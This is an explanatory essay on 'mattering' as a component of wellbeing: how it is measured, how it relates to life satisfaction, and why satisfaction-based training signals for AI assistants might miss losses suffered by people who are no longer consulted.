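# Mattering as a part of wellbeing, and AI assistants that aim at their users' welfare

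## What mattering is and how it is measured

Mattering is being valued by other people and adding value to their lives. Psychologists and sociologists have studied it since 1981, mainly with questionnaires, and have linked it to mental health from adolescence to retirement. It is relevant to AI assistants because companies adjust them to satisfy their users, and an assistant can satisfy its users while other people lose chances to be useful.

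Suppose a manager has worked at an engineering firm for nine years. Colleagues used to stop by to ask which supplier to trust or why the old design failed. Now they ask an AI assistant. It answers in seconds, at any hour, and often better than the manager did, so each colleague is better served. The manager has the same title and salary and fewer interruptions, but nobody asks the manager anything anymore.

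Whether the manager has lost a part of wellbeing is a question for psychology and philosophy, but whether anyone would notice the loss depends on what the assistant's developer measures. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why mattering matters*, the writer Jennifer Breheny Wallace describes asking for help as an act of generosity, because it shows the other person that someone needs them. If Wallace is right, the colleagues who used to take up ten minutes of the manager's day with a request for help were also giving the manager a sign of being needed.

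### The parts of mattering

The sociologist Morris Rosenberg introduced the concept of mattering in a 1981 paper with B. C. McCullough that drew on four large samples of adolescents. *Aligning the Facets of Mattering With Descriptions of the Experiences of Adolescents* (Flett, 2026) describes three components in their account. Attention is the sense that other people notice us and keep track of what is going on with us. Importance is the sense that they value us and see us as significant. Dependence is the sense that they rely on us. A colleague who came to the manager's desk with a question gave the manager a little of all three.

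Later researchers lengthened the list. Rosenberg added the sense that others share our joys and troubles as if these were their own ("ego extension") and that they would miss us if we were gone. After interviewing adults, Nancy Schlossberg added feeling appreciated. Flett proposed feeling uniquely special to someone and, with a co-author, feeling cared about. All of these additions describe something a person receives from others, so dependence is still the only item on the list about what the person does for them.

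The community psychologist Isaac Prilleltensky gave that outward side equal weight. *Mattering at the Intersection of Psychology, Philosophy, and Politics* (Prilleltensky, 2020) describes mattering as two complementary experiences, feeling valued and adding value. Feeling valued comes from others' attention, care and appreciation, so it includes Rosenberg's attention and importance. Adding value comes from making a difference, and is closest to Rosenberg's dependence. Prilleltensky and Prilleltensky (2021), in *The Mattering Effect*, hold that people who feel valued contribute more, and that their contributions earn them more regard. Feeling less valued can likewise lead people to contribute less and so lose regard.

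Being depended on still differs slightly from adding value. If the assistant draws its answers from guides the manager wrote years ago, the manager adds as much value as before, perhaps more, even though no colleague consciously relies on the manager for anything.

Flett's evidence on how much weight ordinary people put on being needed comes from the comments section of *The New York Times*, which had invited student readers to describe a time when they felt they mattered. Flett read 363 responses and sorted them by component of mattering. Being depended on came up most often. One student felt on top of the world after reaching a bolt that their much stronger father and brother couldn't. Another wrote that friends might call out their name only to get help with a math question, but "they chose me to ask instead of anyone." The method is loose, because the students had just read an article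 about mattering and one researcher sorted the responses by what Flett calls a subjective process. Still, a great many students wrote about helping without being told to.

Some of the students also saw that people's feeling of mattering can differ from whether they actually matter. One worried about discovering that the feeling was false, as it would be if someone exploited a person's wish to be important by giving them false signs that they were. People can also matter without recognizing it. *Who Feels They Contribute to U.S. Society?* (Reinhart, Carey and Markus, 2024) quotes a parent who reported having contributed nothing in the past week, despite spending it driving and feeding the children. Across five studies with 7,326 participants, Reinhart and colleagues found that Americans tend to see help given to strangers, such as volunteering, as more of a contribution than help given to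 family. So a person's report of adding value partly reflects what counts as value in their culture.

Dahl, Armstrong-Carter and van den Bos (2024), in *Wanting to matter and learning to care*, observe that researchers have assessed mattering primarily as a subjective sense of one's value to others. To establish whether someone actually matters to others, researchers would have to look beyond that person's own feelings. For a manager, they could ask colleagues or count the questions that colleagues still bring to the manager.

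### Neighbouring ideas

Researchers have most often suspected mattering of being the same thing as self-esteem. In Scientific American's *Do You ‘Matter’ to Others?*, the sociologist John Taylor recalls wondering whether mattering was "the same wine in a different bottle." Taylor's 2001 study of survey data from Toronto removed the doubt by showing that mattering contributed to mental health beyond self-esteem and social support. The two also differ in who does the judging. Self-esteem is a person's judgment of themselves, so the manager may go on thinking, correctly, that few people know the business better.

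A person can also still belong when they don't feel they matter. The manager is still on the team, in the group chat and invited to lunch. In *The Science of Mattering with Prof. Isaac Prilleltensky* (2023), a podcast from the manufacturing company Barry-Wehmiller, Prilleltensky says that a person can belong to a group without feeling that it appreciates their contributions or values what is distinctive about them.

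Purpose means having aims that give one's life direction. The psychologist Carol Ryff made it one of six parts of psychological wellbeing. Purpose does not require anyone else, so someone who spends twenty years working on a dictionary that no one is waiting for still has plenty of it.

Social contribution, a concept from the sociologist Corey Keyes (1998), is the belief that one has something of value to give to society. It overlaps with the adding-value half of mattering, but the recipient is larger and vaguer. A manager at a firm that makes dialysis machines could score high on social contribution even if no colleague needs the manager's help.

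Existential mattering is the sense that one's life is significant in the wider world. *Feeling Important, Feeling Well* (Paradisi, Matera and Nerini, 2024) pooled 30 studies of mattering and wellbeing but excluded research that used the word in this sense, because Rosenberg and McCullough had used it to mean the everyday experience of being important to particular people. The exclusion is sensible, since a person may believe that human life has no wider significance and still be indispensable to their young children.

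### Three kinds of wellbeing measure

Wellbeing has several measures of its own, and they would not all give the same picture of the manager.

Affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. Respondents to a common questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, rate ten pleasant and ten unpleasant feelings. The manager may feel calmer with fewer interruptions, and the score could go up.

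Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. The usual instrument is the five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale, which ten of the samples in Paradisi and colleagues' review completed. Some researchers ask people to judge one domain at a time, such as work, health or money. Paradisi and colleagues treat that as a separate, "holistic" kind, but here it counts as a finer-grained version of life satisfaction. The manager judging a whole life also considers a marriage, a mortgage and a bad knee, so the quiet desk may hardly affect the answer.

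Eudaimonic wellbeing is living and functioning well, as distinct from feeling good. Harvard Pop Center's *Measuring Subjective Well-Being (individual level)* lists the six parts of Ryff's scales: autonomy, environmental mastery, personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Of the three kinds of wellbeing, this comes closest to mattering, since good relationships are part of the score. But none of the six parts specifically measures whether others rely on a person, and someone can have warm relationships, clear aims and growing skills without being relied on.

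### The scales and what they cover

Five questionnaires recur in this field. They differ in which half of mattering they cover, and this is hard to tell from their names.

| Scale | Items and answers | A sample item, paraphrased | Half of mattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Mattering Scale | 5 or 6 items, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a lot) | The extent to which other people rely on you | Mostly feeling valued; one item on dependence |
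| Mattering Index | 24 items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | A good number of people want your counsel on serious matters | Feeling valued in 18 items, adding value in 6 |
| Mattering in Domains of Life Scale | 27 items, on a ladder from 0 to 10 | Where you stand today in making your neighbourhood or city better | Both halves, 12 items each, and 3 on mattering overall |
| Anti-Mattering Scale | 5 items, usually from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a lot) | How often others have treated you as if you did not count | The absence of feeling valued |
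| Keyes's social contribution items | 6 items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) | What you do each day is of no use to your community (reverse-scored) | Adding value, mainly to society at large |

Rosenberg's General Mattering Scale remains the most popular measure. It was used in 17 of the 39 samples in Paradisi and colleagues' review, against five for the Mattering Index and two for the Mattering in Domains of Life Scale. Researchers have since added an item on being cared about. *Examining the Psychometric Properties of Four Mattering Constructs Through Rasch Modeling* (Kaya, Green and colleagues, 2026) tested this six-item version on 888 Turkish students and found that it measures a single dimension, equally well in both sexes and in school and college students. That consistency is useful to a researcher who wants one number, but for the manager it means that one of the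 six items would record the change at work while the other five might not change. It also means that most of what psychologists know about mattering and wellbeing concerns feeling valued.

Gregory Elliott and colleagues built the Mattering Index in 2004 around Rosenberg's three components, which they renamed awareness, importance and reliance. PhenX Toolkit's *Mattering* (2010), a catalogue entry for researchers choosing a measure, gives the full wording and describes the index as a measure of the belief that one makes a difference in others' lives. That description fits the six reliance items, which concern people coming to the respondent for help, support or advice, better than the other 18, which deal with such things as whether people remember the respondent's name or take pride in their successes. One of the 18, on whether anyone really needs the respondent, could also have counted as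 reliance, but the index puts it under importance. The reliance items describe the manager's old role almost exactly. But under the instructions, respondents think of everyone in their lives at once, including family and friends, so a manager whose sister calls every evening for advice might give the same answers as before.

The Mattering in Domains of Life Scale, from Prilleltensky's group, is the only one of the five scales that gives equal room to feeling valued and adding value. Respondents place themselves on a ladder for each, in the domains of self, relationships, work and community (Scarpa, Di Martino and Prilleltensky, 2021, *Mattering Mediates Between Fairness and Well-being*). They do this for the past, present and future, so a single sitting can reveal a decline. The self domain, which covers valuing oneself and adding value to one's own life, falls outside mattering as defined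 here. The manager's loss should appear in the work domain.

The change would show up in the subscale but barely in the total. Suppose the manager's present and expected future ratings for adding value at work each fall from 8 to 4, and nothing else changes. The average over all 27 items drops by 8/27, or about 0.3 of a point on a ten-point ladder. Researchers who want to detect such a change have to report the subscales separately. Many will be tempted to report only the total, because in Scarpa and colleagues' data from 1,051 American adults, a single general factor accounted for 61 percent of the variance that the items had in common. This means that people who feel valued mostly feel that they add value as well. But that pattern describes differences between people under ordinary conditions, so it cannot show whether feeling valued and adding value still go together when a new technology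 takes over one of them.

Flett designed the Anti-Mattering Scale on the view that feeling insignificant is more than a low score on mattering. On this view, people with high scores have been actively given the message that they are unworthy of attention. But *No Laughing Matter* (Baerg MacDonald, Kumar and Schermer, 2020) found that 254 Canadian undergraduates' scores on the scale correlated at 0.65 with their scores on three questions about loneliness, and it suggests that the two may measure the same thing. Whichever view is right, the scale would probably miss the manager, whom nobody has snubbed or ignored. Colleagues are as friendly as before but no longer need to ask the manager questions.

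Keyes's items, by contrast, cover contribution but not whether anyone notices or cares about the contributor. The World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings* gives the wording and the results from 373 adults in Dane County, Wisconsin, whom Keyes's team interviewed by telephone in 1994. Their social contribution scores correlated with two measures of happiness at only 0.27 and 0.20. The higher figure implies that one score accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the other. A short scale with imperfect reliability will understate the link somewhat, but many of those people were evidently happy without much sense of contributing, or felt they contributed without being happy.

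### Assistants that aim at their users' welfare

A welfare-optimizing assistant is one that its developer has trained or selected to raise some measure of its users' wellbeing. Such training builds on a method that developers already use. The assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then adjusts the assistant over many rounds to give answers that score well. To select an assistant, the developer gives different versions to different users and keeps the version with the better results.

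In both cases the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. The mathematics doesn't restrict the score to answer quality, and a developer who cares about welfare has three obvious signals to choose from.

The earliest measure is a user's rating of an answer. When the colleague who wanted to know about the supplier clicks a thumbs-up, the developer knows within seconds which text it was for. Such ratings are easy to collect in enormous numbers, and they record whether the answer pleased the person who asked.

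A user who rates their satisfaction after a conversation can take more into account, such as whether the problem is solved or half an hour was wasted. But the developer gets one score for perhaps twenty answers and has to work out which of them contributed to it.

The slowest signal is users' wellbeing weeks later, which the developer measures with a questionnaire. It might contain any of the three kinds of wellbeing measure or, in principle, a mattering scale. Of the three signals, this one is closest to what the developer wants, but it is by far the hardest to use. Few people reply, and a new baby or a lost job will change someone's score far more than any assistant does. To isolate the assistant's effect, the developer has to randomly assign a large number of users to different versions and compare the group averages.

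The first two signals leave out the manager, who took no part in the conversations the colleagues are rating. The third might include the manager, who could receive the questionnaire as a user of the same assistant and report feeling less useful. But other people's conversations would be the cause. If colleagues on both versions have stopped coming to the manager's desk, the manager's score falls whichever version the manager uses, and comparing the versions shows no difference.

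## The case for relying on reported satisfaction

The simplest way for a developer to ask users about their wellbeing is to leave mattering out of the questionnaire and ask how they feel, or how satisfied they are with their lives. This keeps the questionnaire short. A better reason, which some defenders give, is that wellbeing consists entirely of happiness or satisfaction, so a separate score for mattering would measure something other than wellbeing.

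### Two theories of wellbeing

Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists in pleasant experiences outweighing unpleasant ones. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *What Subjective Wellbeing Is and Why It Matters*, arrive at it by asking what makes other things good. They think health matters because people feel awful when they are sick, and that most other goods matter for similar reasons. On why feelings matter, they write, "No reason can be given – it self-evidently does." On this view, being needed is good for the manager to the extent that it feels good.

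Few philosophers now defend hedonism. Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) attributes its decline to two objections. The first is that hedonism is a "philosophy of swine" which reduces all value to one common denominator. The second is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience a person wants. Layard and De Neve want a common denominator because they see no way to choose between policies without one.

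On the life-satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in a person's own judgement of their life. L. W. Sumner, its leading philosophical defender, sought a theory on which "the subject's point of view on her life is authoritative." *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) quotes this passage before arguing against the theory. The theory can differ from hedonism about the same person. If the manager enjoys the quieter days but judges that life has got worse, a hedonist would say the manager's wellbeing has risen, while Sumner would say it has fallen.

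Layard and De Neve side with hedonism but rely mainly on life satisfaction, because momentary feelings are hard to track over long periods. Plant points out that feeling satisfied with one's life is only one pleasant state among many, so hedonists should treat life satisfaction scores as a proxy.

Plant's main objection to the life-satisfaction theory is that a person's verdict on their life can change on a whim. Someone might decide on Monday that only having studied philosophy matters, and on Tuesday that only being King of England does. According to the theory, that person's life has gone from the best possible to the worst overnight. This is a practical worry for an assistant, since it may be easier to talk users into expecting less than to improve their lives. Sumner would discount satisfaction that came from manipulation or from ignorance of relevant facts, but a rating of 8 out of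 10 doesn't show whether it came from either.

On both theories, asking users about their lives is a better guide to wellbeing than counting thumbs-up clicks. Plant recounts Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning, with a free lifetime supply. The addict satisfies one more desire each day, yet feels no better and would judge their life as a whole to be worse. A developer who adds up approved answers could make the same mistake as someone who adds up the addict's satisfied desires.

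### Counting in life-satisfaction points

Economists have created a unit based on life satisfaction, the wellbeing-adjusted life year or WELLBY. In the Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY*, a person whose life satisfaction rises from 5 to 6 out of 10 for one year gains one WELLBY. A two-point rise for half a year counts the same. *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes the unit as an extension of the quality-adjusted life year, which health services use to compare treatments. *Wellbeing in policy* (What Works Wellbeing, 2020) explains that every person and every point on the scale count equally.

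To evaluate a change that lasts, Layard and De Neve add up its effects over people and years in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, another chapter of their book:

Change in social welfare = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ ΔWᵢₜ

Here ΔWᵢₜ is the change in person i's wellbeing in year t, and δ is the discount rate for uncertainty about the future, officially 1.5 percent a year in Britain.

Unlike the colleagues' ratings of their conversations, this sum includes the manager. Suppose the assistant raises the life satisfaction of 12 colleagues from 7 to 7.1 for a year, while the manager's falls from 4 to 3. The colleagues gain 1.2 WELLBYs and the manager loses 1, for a net gain of 0.2. Layard and De Neve also allow for giving more weight to people who are worse off. If the value of a person's wellbeing is its square root, the colleagues' gains come to about 0.23 and the manager's loss to 0.27, so someone who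 measures only satisfaction can still conclude that the manager's loss outweighs the colleagues' gains.

### Whether a loss of mattering would show

If mattering is good for people, losing it should make them feel worse or judge their lives less favourably, and their satisfaction should fall. Layard and De Neve reason this way about purpose. They expect people with a clear purpose to be happier, but they judge a society by how happy its people are, whatever made them happy. By the same reasoning, a measure of wellbeing that added mattering to satisfaction would count the same benefit twice.

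Life satisfaction responds to much besides money. Layard and De Neve report that income explains about 2 percent of the differences in life satisfaction within countries, while mental health, physical health and relationships explain 20 percent. Frijters and colleagues attribute the pain of recessions mainly to unemployment rather than lost consumption.

Developers also have a methodological reason to leave mattering out of a wellbeing score. Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025), in *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, warn that researchers who use something to measure wellbeing can no longer test whether it causes wellbeing. An assistant that makes people matter less will automatically lower a score that includes mattering, but if it lowered a score that left mattering out, that would be evidence that mattering does people good.

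Even a real fall in satisfaction may be hard to detect. Frijters and colleagues concede that life satisfaction is volatile and that people can answer only in whole numbers, so precise estimates need many respondents. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, so a typical person is about 2 points from the average. A developer would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 points at the usual level of statistical significance. A company with millions of users could survey that many people, but an engineering firm that wanted to know how the assistant affected its managers could not.

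### One number, and who sets the weights

A developer may have to choose between an assistant that leaves people more comfortable and one that leaves them more needed. Layard and De Neve argue that a coherent choice requires a single objective, since an index of several goods needs weights and only a single objective can supply them. They call life satisfaction "democratic" because people do the weighing themselves when they rate their own lives. Frijters and colleagues say that it puts individuals "at the top of the judgement tree." A developer who adds a mattering scale has to decide how much comfort a point of mattering is worth, and apply the same rate to everyone, including both a person content to live alone and a grandmother of nine.

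Frijters and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues on what people say they would choose. Respondents faced hypothetical pairs of options, such as more income with less sleep or the reverse. In 16 of 17 scenarios, at least three quarters of them chose the option they expected to make them happier. Among students, expected happiness accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices. Adding eleven other aspects of life, including sense of purpose and social status, raised that to 41 percent. People may still care about purpose despite the small increase, since many probably expect a purposeful life to be a happy one, in which case the happiness rating already includes it. Defenders of satisfaction think a summary should include purpose in this way.

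The philosopher Daniel Haybron doubts that most people know how to add up the good and bad things in their lives, so any total will be largely arbitrary. Plant opposes the life-satisfaction theory but thinks its supporters have a reply: if people are the authorities on their lives, they may add them up however they like. This reply defends the theory better than it defends the measure, because a developer still needs scores that change when lives get better or worse. The scores do carry some information about this. For example, Plant notes that people who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them.

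Experts still choose which questions people are asked. Layard and De Neve reject the eudaimonic question of whether the things one does are worthwhile, partly because people can be wrong about it. They observe that the Nazis thought what they did was worthwhile. This objection also applies to questionnaires about adding value, since people can believe that they help others when they don't. But a developer who drops such questions for that reason overrules some of the respondents' judgments about their own lives, which the appeal to democracy was meant to prevent.

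### The correlation studies

Some psychologists reach a similar conclusion without settling what wellbeing is. If people who report high satisfaction nearly always score high on eudaimonic measures too, a second questionnaire may not be worth the trouble.

The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?* describes the best-known evidence, a 2016 study of 7,617 adults from 109 countries by David Disabato and others. Feeling good and functioning well had a correlation of 0.96. This is a latent correlation, which estimates how closely two underlying traits are related after a statistical model removes random error from the answers, so it is usually higher than the correlation between the raw scores.

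In *Measuring well-being*, Goodman, Disabato and colleagues (2017) then compared satisfaction and affect with PERMA, Martin Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Among 517 people recruited online, the latent correlation between the two was 0.98. Seligman replied in 2018 that he found the result convincing and that the other elements probably led to satisfaction and affect. He also pointed out that the PERMA questionnaire includes three negative-emotion questions and one on overall satisfaction, so some of the correlation came from overlap between the measures.

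In their 2025 review, Disabato and colleagues report latent correlations of 0.62 to 0.98 between kinds of wellbeing across six samples. The smallest sample had 472 clinical participants, and the largest was the 7,617 adults of the 2016 study. In the largest sample, the kinds of wellbeing also had similar correlations with other outcomes, differing by 0.07 on average. Separating the kinds improved the statistical fit in every sample, though Disabato and colleagues question whether the improvement was always worth the added complexity.

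The size of the correlation depends partly on the method. Most of these models let each question count toward only one kind of wellbeing. If a question reflects two kinds, the model can account for the overlap only by estimating a higher correlation between them. When Mohsen Joshanloo let every question count toward every kind, the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.60. Goodman and colleagues did the same with their 517 participants and got 0.85 instead of 0.98, but the two factors no longer matched the original pair.

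The newest large study, by Bjørndal, Nes and colleagues (2023), comes closer to measuring mattering because it included questions about feeling useful and about contributing to other people's happiness. *The structure of well-being* analysed 17,417 Norwegian adults' answers to 37 questions, including these two. The answers formed six groups, including life satisfaction and social relationships, and all six reflected one general factor. A second sample of 2,125 adults fitted the same pattern. The six groups accounted for only 53 and 51 percent of the variation in the answers to the two questions. Some of the remaining variation is random error, but some could come from people who are satisfied without feeling useful.

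Disabato and colleagues don't recommend abandoning specific scales. They say positive affect and meaning in life are clearly different, and report correlations between them that often range from 0.38 to 0.54. They support a single score because it concisely summarizes differences between people, but a developer wants to know what happens to the same people after they start using an assistant.

### A calculation with comfort and mattering

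Some arithmetic shows how far apart those two questions are. Let satisfaction be half comfort and half mattering:

S = ½C + ½M

If comfort and mattering (M) each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.62, the lowest latent correlation that the 2025 review reports for its six samples, then the variance of satisfaction (S) is ¼ + ¼ + ½ × 0.62 = 0.81, and its standard deviation is 0.9. The covariance of S with M is ½ × 0.62 + ½ = 0.81, so their correlation is 0.81 / (0.9 × 1) = 0.9. Many psychologists would take that as a sign that the two scales measure nearly the same thing.

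Suppose an assistant raises everyone's comfort by 2 and lowers everyone's mattering by 1. Satisfaction changes by ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = +0.5. In this example, people whose satisfaction is 0.5 higher than others' also have mattering about 0.5 higher on average. A developer who relied on that pattern would conclude that mattering had risen by 0.5, when it had fallen by 1. Repeating the survey would not reveal the mistake, because each score changed by the same amount for everyone, which leaves the correlation at 0.9.

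The correlation between satisfaction and mattering across people can mislead because it may come from causes that the assistant doesn't affect. A cheerful temperament, for example, might make someone both more satisfied and more sought after. Bjørndal and colleagues' twin data suggest that genetic differences account for about 40 percent of the variation in general wellbeing. To find out whether satisfaction and mattering change together when people start using an assistant, researchers have to measure both before and after, preferably with a comparison group that doesn't use it.

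A defender of satisfaction can accept this arithmetic and ask what is wrong with the outcome. Mattering makes up half of the formula. If those are the person's own weights, they have given up one unit of mattering for two of comfort and are glad of the exchange, much as someone might accept a longer commute for a house with a garden. Perhaps they are better off. The defender concedes that a satisfaction score can't show what has happened to mattering, but argues that a developer doesn't need to know. That argument is only as strong as the theory that wellbeing is satisfaction.

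The reply also depends on when the developer measures satisfaction. Suppose the gain in comfort shrinks from 2 to 0.5 after the first year, as people get used to the assistant, while the loss of mattering stays at 1. Satisfaction is then 0.5 above its old level in the first year and 0.25 below it in every later year. Without discounting, the gains and losses cancel by the end of the third year, and from the fourth the person is worse off overall. A WELLBY calculation covering those years would include the losses, but a single questionnaire sent after six weeks would record only the gain.

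## The case for measuring mattering separately

Many psychologists and economists think wellbeing has several parts that people can feel and report on, and that satisfaction is only one of them. On this view, someone who gives up one unit of mattering for two of comfort has gained one good and lost another. A rise in satisfaction doesn't cancel the loss, and a developer who wants to detect that loss needs a separate score for mattering.

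Separate scores for satisfaction and mattering also let a developer test whether losing mattering makes people less satisfied. Disabato and colleagues warned that researchers can't test whether something causes wellbeing once they have made it part of the wellbeing score.

Longer questionnaires get fewer replies, though, so adding questions about mattering is justified only if people want to matter for more than the satisfaction it brings, and if a mattering scale picks up something that questions about purpose, self-esteem and belonging miss.

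### What people would choose

Layard and De Neve argued that an index of several goods needs weights, which only a single objective can supply. Economists have tried to get the weights from people's choices instead. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) collected 136 goods that philosophers, psychologists and economists have proposed as parts of wellbeing, and asked about 4,600 American adults to choose between bundles of them.

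Each respondent faced 30 hypothetical choices, 11 of them personal decisions and the rest about national policy. In every case there were two options, which differed for the next four years in two, three, four or six respects. One option might rate "much higher" on financial security, for example, and the other "much higher" on the quality of family relationships. Respondents said which they preferred and whether they preferred it slightly, somewhat or much. A computer picked the goods and the size of the differences at random, so the researchers could use a regression to separate the influence of each good:

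Preference = α + Σⱼ βⱼ Δwⱼ + error

Here Δwⱼ is the difference between the two options in good j, βⱼ is the weight of that good, and α accounts for a slight tendency to pick the first option. Preferences and differences both run from −1 to +1. A weight of 0.3 means that moving a good from "much higher" in one option to "much higher" in the other shifts the average answer by 30 percent of the scale. To calculate a change in someone's wellbeing, a government or a developer would measure the change in each good, multiply it by its weight and add the results.

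The item closest to adding value was the sense of "making a difference, actively contributing to the well-being of other people" and improving the world. It ranked 18th of 108 goods in personal decisions, with a weight of 0.29. Life satisfaction ranked 11th with 0.31, a difference well within the margin of error. The item for feeling valued, having people around you who think well of you and treat you with respect, ranked 26th with 0.27.

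The manager's situation resembles one of these choices. Suppose one job rates much higher on making a difference (weight 0.29) and another much higher on feeling relaxed (weight 0.22). The predicted preference for the first job is 0.29 − 0.22 = 0.07. This is half of what counts as a slight preference (0.14), so the average respondent would barely favor the first job.

In the policy votes, where each option affected everyone in the country, contributing to others rose to 4th with a weight of 0.32 and life satisfaction fell to 53rd with 0.18. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But people who vote for a society in which everyone contributes may be thinking partly of the help they would receive.

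The result also depends on wording. "Having a role to play in society" sounds much like contributing, yet it ranked 100th in personal decisions, with a weight of 0.10. Respondents may also have described the people they would like to be. Social status and power over others had negative weights, even though Benjamin and colleagues cite plenty of evidence that people value their relative position. If respondents understated how much they value status, they may also have overstated how much they value helping.

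The researchers told respondents to assume that the two options were equal in every respect not listed. If respondents did so, the weight on contributing shows how much they value it when satisfaction stays the same. Someone who thinks wellbeing is satisfaction expects that weight to be zero. But it is hard to imagine helping people more while becoming no more satisfied, so some respondents probably counted the satisfaction too. Benjamin and colleagues accept that an index would need to avoid counting overlapping goods twice.

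Their main analysis also gives everyone the same weights, though they say governments should avoid doing this. A better survey would estimate separate weights for each person, or at least for each group of similar people, so that someone content to live alone wouldn't be scored with the same weights as a grandmother of nine.

Even personal weights would apply only to small changes. Most people value a good more as they have less of it, so the manager might hardly miss a few questions out of fifty a week but care a great deal about the last colleague who still asks. Benjamin and colleagues show that if preferences work this way, a fall in the index means the person is worse off, however large the change, but a rise after a large change could mean either a gain or a loss, because the old weights may undervalue what the person lost. If an assistant took over most of the manager's advisory work,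 a rise in the index would therefore not show whether the manager had gained.

### Mattering and a meaningful life

*The Science of Meaning in Life* (King and Hicks, 2021) reports a consensus that the sense of a meaningful life has three components: coherence (the sense that one's life makes sense), purpose and existential mattering. *Meaning Is About Mattering* (Costin and Vignoles, 2020) tested how well each component predicts agreement with statements such as "My life as a whole has meaning."

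| Study | Participants | Mattering | Purpose | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a single survey | 314 social media users | 0.31* | 0.38* | 0.15 |
| 2: two surveys a month apart | 168 students, of whom 126 returned | 0.22* | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 3: two surveys a month apart | 442 people recruited online, of whom 326 returned | 0.21* | 0.08 | −0.03 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Each coefficient gives the expected difference in meaning, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that component and are equal on the other two. The first study also controlled for mood. The second and third controlled for how meaningful people had found their lives a month earlier, so their coefficients relate to changes in meaning during that month.

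Purpose was most strongly associated with meaning in the single survey, but in both follow-ups mattering was the only component that predicted later meaning. The follow-ups are better evidence about which feeling comes first, and Costin and Vignoles registered their prediction for the third study before collecting the data. Finding life meaningful did not significantly predict a stronger sense of mattering a month later, although the coefficients of 0.19 and 0.11 came close to significance.

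The evidence that mattering predicts meaning is stronger than the evidence that it predicts meaning better than purpose does. In the third study, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.32 for mattering and from −0.05 to 0.18 for purpose, so the true values could be the same. Surveys a month apart also cannot rule out a common cause. For example, falling in love might make someone feel first that they matter and a few weeks later that life is meaningful.

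A larger difficulty in applying these results to the manager is that they concern existential mattering. Participants responded to statements such as "Given the vastness of the universe, my life does not matter." A devout manager might firmly reject that statement even on a day when nobody at the firm needed anything. Costin and Vignoles suggest that people feel their lives matter because they matter to those around them. Pachana and Baumeister (2021), in *Better Later Than Never*, also think it may be hard to keep believing that one's life matters without believing that one matters to others, but neither pair tested this.

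Other research indicates that feeling one matters in the universe and feeling one matters to other people play different roles. *More Than a Momentary Blip in the Universe* (2023) reports five studies with 3,141 participants on why religious people find their lives more meaningful. Their sense of mattering in the universe fully accounted for the link, while their sense of mattering to other people accounted for only part of it. Asking people about their place in the universe is therefore a poor substitute for asking about their place at work.

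Guthrie, Maffly-Kipp and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal mattering and the experience of meaning in life*, studied the feeling of being important to other people. In their first two studies, this feeling helped predict how meaningful people found their lives, even after the researchers controlled for purpose, coherence and the feeling of mattering to the universe. In the third, an experiment, making people feel more important to others also made them feel that life was more meaningful. They conclude that mattering to other people contributes to meaning at least as much as mattering to the universe does.

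The experiment is the best evidence that the feeling of mattering to others makes a difference, because the researchers changed the feeling themselves. But it leaves much uncertain about the manager's case. It tested a boost to the feeling, while the manager's loss would build up over months at work, and a loss may not have the opposite effect of a gain. The experiment also concerned feeling valued rather than adding value. If colleagues kept praising the manager but never asked for help, the manager might still feel important to them while adding less value.

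Even specialists combine different meanings of mattering. An article from Texas A&M University (2025) about the research of Joshua Hicks, one of Guthrie's co-authors, describes mattering as the feeling of being significant "to people and the world." A question in those words could get the same answer from someone whose family adores them and someone who expects to be remembered for a theorem. A developer would have to ask separately about mattering to people and mattering to the world.

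### Overlap with self-esteem and belonging

A critic could accept that feeling important to others makes life seem meaningful, but argue that mattering scales only measure self-esteem or belonging under a new name. Costin and Vignoles anticipated this objection. In their first study, they also measured how much people liked themselves, how competent and in control they felt, and whether they felt they fitted in. These scores correlated with mattering, purpose and coherence at 0.37 to 0.63. Even at 0.63, two scores share only about 40 percent of their variation.

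That shows the scales are distinct, but not that mattering predicts anything the others don't. Neither of the follow-up surveys measured self-esteem or belonging, so people who felt they mattered may have found more meaning a month later because they liked themselves or felt accepted. Taylor's Toronto study did adjust for self-esteem and social support, and mattering still predicted mental health. But *The Forms and Mechanisms by Which Social Relationships Impact Depression*, a thesis on older adults, found that a sense of mattering did not explain how social engagement relates to depression.

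The choice data also show that respondents evidently distinguished contributing from belonging. If they had thought of the two as the same good, they should have given them the same weight. In the personal decisions that Benjamin and colleagues studied, contributing to others had a weight of 0.29, while a sense of community, belonging and connection had a weight of 0.16. Pride and respect for oneself also had a weight of 0.29, so the weights alone can't show whether respondents distinguished contributing from self-esteem.

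### Feeling useful and later health

If feeling useless made people ill, a developer would have a reason to track that feeling even if satisfaction scores held steady. Gruenewald, Karlamangla and colleagues (2007), in *Feelings of Usefulness to Others, Disability, and Mortality in Older Adults*, asked Americans aged 70 to 79 how often they felt useful to friends and family. All were in good shape for their age, and none needed help with basic tasks such as bathing or dressing. The researchers then followed 1,030 of them for seven years, during which 252 died.

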